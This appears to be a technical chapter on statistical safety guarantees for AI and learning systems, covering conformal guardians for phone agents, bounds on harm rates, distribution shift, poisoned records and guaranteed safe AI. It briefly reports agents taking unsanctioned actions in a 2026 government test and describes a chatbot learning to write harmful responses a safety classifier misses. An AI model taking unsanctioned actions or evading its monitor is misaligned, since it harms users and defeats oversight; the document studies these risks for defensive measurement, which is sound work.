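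*CORA* (2026) adds a guardian model to an agent that operates a phone. The guardian assesses each proposed action before the agent carries it out, and conformal risk control limits the rate of harmful actions that get through. *CORA* reports that the system met its target on held-out data and increased the agent's success rate on harmless navigation tasks. The user still has to choose whether the limit applies to each action or to each task, because a low rate of harm per action can add up over a long task.

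These guarantees usually require the calibration cases and new cases to be exchangeable, and an agent that keeps learning breaks that condition. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi, 2026) addresses a language model that an organisation keeps updating during use. The method runs a separate betting test, of the kind described for CVaR, for each possible cut-off. The error rate of these tests stays within its limit however long they run, so the operator can check the evidence after every round. The drawback is that the method has to divide δ among the cut-offs.

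### A worked example with 122 agent runs

Applying the definitions to the same test produces different results. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 agent runs. The figures below combine runs from several models with safeguards switched off, so they don't show how any deployed system behaves.

For a chance constraint, each run is an episode, and harm means at least one unsanctioned action. Harm occurred in 10 of 122 runs, which gives an estimated probability of 8.2% and an exact 95% binomial interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. A one-sided test with δ = 5% gives an upper bound of 13.5%, so these runs would pass a limit of 15% but fail a limit of 10%, even though the observed rate is below 10%.

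The interval assumes the runs are independent, and it applies only to this mix of models. If one model produced all ten harmful runs, 8.2% would be too low for that model and too high for the others.

A limit on expected cost can assign a cost of 1 to each unsanctioned action. The estimated expected cost is then 19/122, or 0.16 per run. This is 1.9 times the probability of harm because harmful runs averaged 1.9 unsanctioned actions. An upper bound on the expected cost depends on how the 19 actions were spread over the ten harmful runs, which the totals don't show. If they were spread as evenly as possible, the t bound would be about 0.24. If one run had ten and the others had one each, it would be about 0.30.

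Neither figure measures severity. Reading a file without permission and deleting a company's backups would each count as one action. Suppose the cost of each run were a severity score for its worst action. If all ten harmful runs scored 1, the average cost would be 0.08 per run, but if one of them scored 1,000, it would be 8.3. The probability of harm would be 8.2% in both cases.

The worst 5% of the sample is about six runs, so the estimated CVaR at that level would depend only on how severe those six are, not on the 112 clean runs. A confidence bound would also require knowing the highest possible score. Ten harmful runs give little information about that maximum, and none about disasters that happen once in 10,000 runs.

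### Estimating the rate of very rare outputs

Some harmful outputs are too rare to appear in a test of practical size. If a model gives dangerous instructions in one response per million, a service that produces 10 million responses a day will give them about ten times a day. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in a million would take about 3 million responses without a failure.

Language models assign a probability to every token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a particular harmful text gives the chance that a model will produce that text in response to a given prompt. A developer can therefore calculate a chance as small as one in 100 million without sampling millions of responses. Repeating the calculation for thousands of prompts shows how the highest value rises as the number of prompts grows. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of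 a once-in-a-century flood from a shorter record, provides formulas for extending this trend to more prompts.

In the following invented example, the exponent shrinks by a fifth each time the number of prompts increases tenfold:

| Number of prompts | Highest probability of the harmful text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10⁸ | Calculated |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10^6.4, or 2.5 million | Calculated |
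| 10,000 | 1 in 10^5.1, or 130,000 | Calculated |
| 10 million | 1 in 10^2.6, or 420 | Extrapolated |

None of the first 10,000 prompts looks alarming, but the trend suggests that among 10 million prompts, at least one would produce the text about once in 420 attempts. This forecast is sensitive to the trend: it would be 1 in 5,400 if the exponent shrank by 10% with each tenfold increase in prompts after the first 10,000, and 1 in 57 if it shrank by 30%.

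The developer can check the method by fitting the trend to 1,000 prompts and comparing the forecast with the results from 100,000. A good match would justify some trust in forecasts for even more prompts, which could help the developer decide whether to delay a release or add monitoring. The forecast would still cover only the texts the developer thought to check, and a model can phrase the same dangerous instructions in many other ways.

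The binomial bound holds whatever the true rate is, but an extrapolation holds only if the trend continues beyond the data, which the data can't establish. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model comply every time. A sample of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing all of them, and the fitted trend would then look the same as if they didn't exist. The forecast could be wrong by any amount, and no confidence level calculated from the fitted curve would account for that error.

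## When the assumptions behind a guarantee fail

A forecast of rare outputs goes wrong if the trend changes beyond the data. The proofs behind safety tests also depend on assumptions: the bound is accurate, conditions stay the same, the records are true, nobody has already used the test data, and g measures the harm people care about. If one of these is false, the test still returns a policy and a confidence level, with no visible sign of the problem.

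### The t bound and rare harm

The t bound can fail badly when harm is rare. Policy C causes harm of size 100 on one day in 1,000, so its average cost is 0.1 per day. With a limit of 0.05 on average cost, it would still pass the earlier test 37% of the time, although δ is 5%. It passes whenever the 1,000 days of data include no bad day, because the sample average and standard deviation are then both 0, and so is the bound.

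Some policies are even more likely to slip through. Suppose a policy causes the same harm slightly more often than one day in 2,000, which puts its average just above the limit:

| Days of data | Expected number of bad days | Chance that the t bound approves the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 12% |
| 30,000 | 15 | 7% |
| 200,000 | 100 | 6% |

The accuracy of the bound depends on how many bad days the sample contains, not on its total size. The 10,000 days here include only about five bad ones, too few for a t-test to give a reliable bound.

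This is consistent with the résumé experiment, in which the t version broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials. Every applicant in that experiment had some prediction error, so every data point contributed to the spread. The result provides little evidence about harms absent from most of the data.

Other bounds avoid this failure by allowing for harm that may not appear in the sample. The table assumes that the sample contains no harm and that the highest possible cost is 100.

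| Bound | Upper bound after 1,000 harm-free days | Harm-free days needed to pass a limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Student t | 0 | 2 |
| Exact binomial, multiplied by 100 | 0.30 | 6,000 |
| Bernstein with sample variance | 0.86 | 17,000 |
| Hoeffding | 3.9 | 6 million |

A test based on Hoeffding's inequality would reject C, but with fewer than 6 million days of data it would also reject a policy that never causes harm. The binomial version, which treats every harmful day as if it had the highest possible cost, is much more practical for a policy like C.

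Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the user of a quasi-Seldonian algorithm might not know which false assumptions it relies on, and they ask designers to state them clearly. For a t bound on harm, reporting the number of harmful episodes in the safety data would also help. If there were only a few, the user should choose another bound.

### Conditions that change after the test

Even an exact bound covers only the distribution that produced the data. Suppose a chatbot responds harmfully to 0.5% of ordinary prompts and to half of all adversarial ones. If 0.1% of the test prompts are adversarial, its harm rate is 0.55%, which is within a limit of 1%. If adversarial prompts rise to 5% after release, the harm rate becomes 3%. A larger test with the same mix of prompts would only have measured the 0.55% more precisely.

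Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their language model guarantee assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as prompts in training. They warn that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. A system can also change the distribution of its own inputs. For example, people who learn how a model scores loan applications may fill in their forms differently.

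One repair is to specify a set of possible changes in advance and prove that the constraint holds under all of them. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues listed guarantees for slightly different future data as an open question. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues partly answered it in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022), which presents a class of algorithms called Shifty. These algorithms provide high-confidence fairness guarantees that still hold when the make-up of the population changes, for both known and unknown shifts, without training data from the new population.

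The earlier example of a treatment that harms 5% of men and 11% of women shows how such a guarantee can work. In a trial with equal numbers of men and women, the harm rate is 8%. If women make up 80% of patients at another hospital, the rate there is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 11% = 9.8%. The user can calculate this from the trial by giving more weight to the women's results. If the share of women is unknown but lies within a stated range, the treatment has to pass at every share in that range.

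The table shows how many trial participants the user would need to establish that the harm rate is at most 12%, using a t bound with δ = 5% and assuming that the sample harm rates equal the true ones.

| Share of women the guarantee covers | Highest harm rate in that range | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the trial | 8% | 125 |
| 80% | 9.8% | 720 |
| Anything from 50% to 90% | 10.4% | 1,700 |
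| Anything from 0% to 100% | 11% | 5,300 |

The wider ranges need more data because the worst case is closer to the limit and depends more on one group's results. The user doesn't have to divide δ among the possible shares, because a treatment that is unsafe at some share can pass only if the test at that share wrongly passes it, which happens with probability at most δ.

This calculation assumes that the harm rate within each group stays the same. If the women at the new hospital are older and the treatment harms 15% of them, the overall harm rate could exceed 12% even though the share of women is within the stated range. A user could define groups by both age and sex, but would need enough data from each group and would still have to know which characteristics matter.

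*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* reports experiments on US census data and on university entrance exams and later student success, in which Shifty's models avoided bias under demographic shift and those from existing methods did not. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, repeated the experiments on the same data sets with slightly adjusted code. Such experiments can test whether the algorithm copes with the shifts it was designed for, but not whether a real population will stay within the range the user chose. Shifty also computes its upper bound with Student's t-test, so the bound is only as reliable as that approximation.

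Reweighting can't account for cases that never appeared in the data, such as a new way of phrasing a harmful request. The operator can only assume that every such case leads to harm. If new kinds of prompts make up at most a share w of future prompts, the harm rate can rise by at most w. Chandak and colleagues' confidence band allows for changed conditions in the same way. The chatbot with a harm rate of 0.55% would stay within its 1% limit if new kinds of prompts made up no more than 0.45% of the total. No test before release can establish that share, so the operator would have to keep labelling samples of real prompts and withdraw the model if the harm rate rose.

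### False records

Some records are wrong. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give the example of a system for treating sepsis that learned from data based on doctors' handwritten notes. They studied how far false records can move a safety test that uses importance sampling to compare a new policy with a baseline. In their analysis, rewards are between 0 and 1, and a policy passes if a lower confidence bound on its expected reward is at least the baseline's expected reward.

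They measure the damage with **α-security**. (This α is an amount of reward, unlike the tail fraction and the conformal limit in earlier sections.) Suppose the new policy is worse than the baseline and the data contain k false records. The test is α-secure if, whatever those records contain,

Pr(lower bound ≥ baseline's expected reward + α) < δ

α is how much the user would have to raise the threshold to keep the original guarantee. A smaller α means a more robust test.

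For a test based on Hoeffding's inequality with n genuine records, Ozisik and Thomas prove that the following α is always enough:

α = W × [√(ln(1/δ) / 2n) − √(ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k)) + k / (n + k)]

W is the largest possible importance weight. The last term in the brackets is the share of records that are false. The difference between the square roots is much smaller, and arises because extra records make the margin of error look narrower than it should be. The formula multiplies everything by W because a record with weight W counts W times.

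The next table applies this to the earlier example in which the old policy chooses between two actions at random for 20 steps. It assumes 1,500 genuine records, one false record and δ = 5%.

| New policy | Largest weight, W | α for one false record |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the old policy | 1 | 0.0007 |
| Chooses the first action 60% of the time | 38 | 0.026 |
| Always chooses the first action | 1 million | 710 |

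A shift of 710 is enormous when rewards can't exceed 1, but it would not make a bad policy pass. Hoeffding's margin of error is also proportional to W, so the lower bound could start about 33,000 below zero. For any large W, it takes 49 false records to outweigh the margin when there are 1,500 genuine ones.

The number of false records needed grows only with the square root of the amount of data. With 150,000 genuine records, about 475 false ones would be enough, which is 0.3% of the total instead of 3.2%. If a fixed 1% of a hospital's records are wrong, collecting more records can therefore make the test less secure, at least in the worst case.

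Many practitioners use weighted importance sampling, which divides each weight by the sum of all the weights. The resulting estimate is biased, but it stays between 0 and 1 and is usually more accurate. In the worst case, α is only slightly above 1, but a change of 1 covers the whole range of rewards, so a single false record could make the worst policy look like the best.

### Capping the weights

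Ozisik and Thomas's remedy, Panacea, reduces every importance weight above a cap, c, to c. The user specifies the largest number of false records the data might contain and the α they will accept. The algorithm then replaces W with c in the formula above and solves for c. With 1,500 genuine records, δ = 5% and α = 0.1, the cap is about 148 if the data may contain one false record and about 3 if it may contain 50.

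They tested this in two simulations. In one, an agent crosses a 3 × 3 grid, and in the other, a bolus calculator doses a simulated diabetes patient. Each simulation compared a baseline policy with a worse one, whose expected reward was 0.728 against the baseline's 0.797 on the grid, and 0.145 against 0.218 for the patient. The researchers added false records to 1,500 genuine ones and repeated this 750 times. The table shows how many false records it took for the average lower bound to reach the baseline's reward, at which point the worse policy passed almost every time.

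| Estimate | α chosen by the user | Grid | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no cap | – | 49 | 49 |
| Ordinary, capped | 5 | 50 | 49 |
| Ordinary, capped | 1 | 55 | 53 |
| Ordinary, capped | 0.5 | 68 | 59 |
| Ordinary, capped | 0.1 | Never | Never |
| Weighted, no cap | – | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted, capped | 1 | Never | 1 |
| Weighted, capped | 0.5 | Never | 65 |
| Weighted, capped | 0.01 | Never | 65 |

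"Never" covers tests with up to about 150 false records. Without a cap, the weighted estimate failed after one false record because it was accurate enough to put the two policies close together, so a small change reversed their order. The 49 records for the ordinary estimate are also few. Ozisik and Thomas compare them to a morning's data from an incorrectly set insulin pump.

A cap is useful only if α is small. The baseline on the grid earns 0.797 out of a possible 1. To keep the original guarantee with α = 0.5, the user would have to require a reward of 1.297, which no policy can earn. With α = 0.1, the required reward would be 0.897, which a much better policy could earn. Capping also lowers the estimated reward of good policies, so the algorithm will keep the baseline more often.

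Applying the same cap to costs would be dangerous, because lowering the weights would make a harmful policy look safer. A user who wants to limit harm should first convert each cost into a reward, for example by subtracting it from the highest possible cost. Any error from capping then makes the policy look more harmful than it is.

The main difficulty is knowing how many records are false. In the experiments, Panacea received the correct number. A hospital would have to estimate it, perhaps by checking a random sample of records against their original sources. If the estimate were too low, the guarantee would not hold.

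### Testing again after a failure

A user who receives No Solution Found will often want to change something and try again. Even with new safety data for every attempt, the overall chance of failure grows with the number of attempts. A hospital that updated its policy every month for five years would run the test 60 times, and at δ = 5% the chance of approving at least one unsafe policy could reach 95%.

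The user can prevent this by dividing δ among all the attempts. If the number of attempts is known, each can have an equal share. Otherwise, attempt k can have an error rate of δ/(k(k + 1)), because these rates add up to no more than δ however many attempts there are. The last column shows how much more data the tenth attempt would need than a single test at 5%, using Hoeffding's inequality.

| Plan | First attempt | Second attempt | Tenth attempt | Total over ten attempts | Extra data for the tenth |
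|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 5% | 5% | 5% | Up to 50% | None |
| Ten equal shares | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | Up to 5% | 77% |
| No fixed number of attempts | 2.5% | 0.83% | 0.045% | Under 5% | 157% |

Budgeting therefore has a fairly small downside, but the user has to start before the first attempt. Someone who has used the full 5% on a failed test has none left for a second.

With a budget, a user can test several candidates on the same safety data, provided that they learn only whether each one passed. The procedure would then propose the same second candidate after any failure of the first, so the second does not depend on the details of the safety data. If the user also sees how narrowly the first candidate failed and adjusts the second accordingly, the safety data have influenced the choice. If the software reports the result as one of ten grades, for example, there are up to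 10 possible second candidates and 100 possible third ones, and the budget has to cover them all.

A reusable holdout reduces this leakage by adding noise to the results reported from the test data. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether testing several candidates this way would work better than testing one. They also suggest **confidence sequences**, bounds that hold at every sample size at once. A user could then keep adding data and retesting the same candidate until it passed, without the probability of error exceeding δ.

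Relaxing the limit for a candidate that has already failed does not use up any of δ. If the upper bound on its harm rate is 5.9%, that bound holds with the same 95% confidence whether the user's original limit was 5% or 6%. But a user who relaxes the limit accepts more harm than they originally intended.

### Harms that nobody specified

Even with perfect data, a perfect test covers only the harm that g measures. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not address "the problem of avoiding undesirable behavior that the user never considered". In their insulin experiment, for example, many policies that passed the test for low glucose increased the time spent with high glucose.

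They also ran the experiment with different starting ranges, 20 to 30 for CR and 5 to 10 for CF, which caused both low and high glucose. Policies that passed the same test then reduced both. Whether an unlisted harm rises or falls can therefore depend on the starting ranges, and the guarantee does not affect which happens.

Adding a constraint for every conceivable harm is impractical because each one requires data and makes it harder for any policy to pass. Some constraints also require difficult judgements. Thomas and colleagues ask whether a slight increase in mildly low glucose would be acceptable in return for a significant decrease in high glucose, and how to quantify "slight", "mildly" and "significant", but they leave these decisions to practitioners. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Security Analysis* (2020) recommended warning casual readers that a mathematical guarantee does not replace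 a field's own safety requirements, and that diabetes treatment would still need medical oversight. Ozisik and Thomas included this warning in their paper.

A gradual release can reveal some harms that nobody listed. If a new policy causes an unexpected side effect in 1% of patients, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the first 299 patients will experience it. But someone has to notice the effect and connect it to the policy, so doctors should ask patients open questions as well as recording the outcomes in g. A gradual release will not catch harms that take years to develop.

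A constraint can also measure a proxy for the harm it is meant to limit. Suppose a test shows that a classifier flags at most 1% of a chatbot's responses as harmful. If the classifier misses a tenth of harmful responses and raises no false alarms, the true harm rate is at most about 1.1%. If further training teaches the chatbot to write harmful responses of which the classifier catches only one in five, the true rate could be 5% while the measured rate stays at 1%. A learned cost model has the same weakness.

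Measurements can drift even if the policy doesn't change. If a glucose sensor starts to read 10 mg/dL too high, it will record 75 when the true level is 65, and that time won't count toward a constraint on time below 70.

The remedy is to regularly compare the substitute with the real harm. For the chatbot, people could label a random sample of about 3,000 responses that the classifier did not flag. If they found no harmful ones, the user could be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of unflagged responses are harmful. The user would have to repeat the check after each round of training, because the new policy may produce new kinds of harmful responses that the classifier misses. The patient could compare the sensor's readings with blood tests.

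### Verifying a system against a model of the world

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or bounds the probability that it does. The shield that stops a car before a line is a simple case. Its model describes braking, its specification is that the car must not cross the line, and its proof shows that the margin never falls below zero.

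A proof is attractive because it can cover situations that have never occurred. A test on recorded drives provides little evidence about speeds that no driver has tried, but a correct model of braking covers every speed. If the proof covers every situation, it also holds when some situations become more or less frequent. A detailed model could also let the specification refer to actual injuries instead of a substitute such as a classifier's score.

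A safety proof is about a model of the system, so its guarantee depends on the model being correct. Suppose a verifier shows that the probability of disaster is at most one in a million if the model is correct, but the user is only 99% sure that it is. The user can conclude only that the probability of disaster is at most about 1%. A stronger proof would barely change this figure, because almost all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. If people learn the model from data, they also need to know how accurate it is, which brings back the problems of limited samples and changed conditions.

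Critics can also doubt whether anyone could build an adequate model of the systems that matter most. Engineers understand brakes well, but nobody has equations that predict how a particular patient will respond to every drug, or how millions of people will react to a chatbot's advice. The specification also remains incomplete. A model that leaves out a drug's effect on the kidneys can't be used to predict kidney damage, and even a model that includes the effect won't prevent the damage unless someone has specified that kidney damage is unacceptable.

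Defenders can reply that a model does not have to be exact. It could allow for any road surface from dry tarmac to ice, and the proof would then hold for all of them, although the car would have to drive more slowly. The system could also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup policy when they disagree. This argument is convincing for a car that can stop safely at the roadside, but much less so when the first sign that the model is wrong is the harm itself, as with a fatal reaction to a drug.
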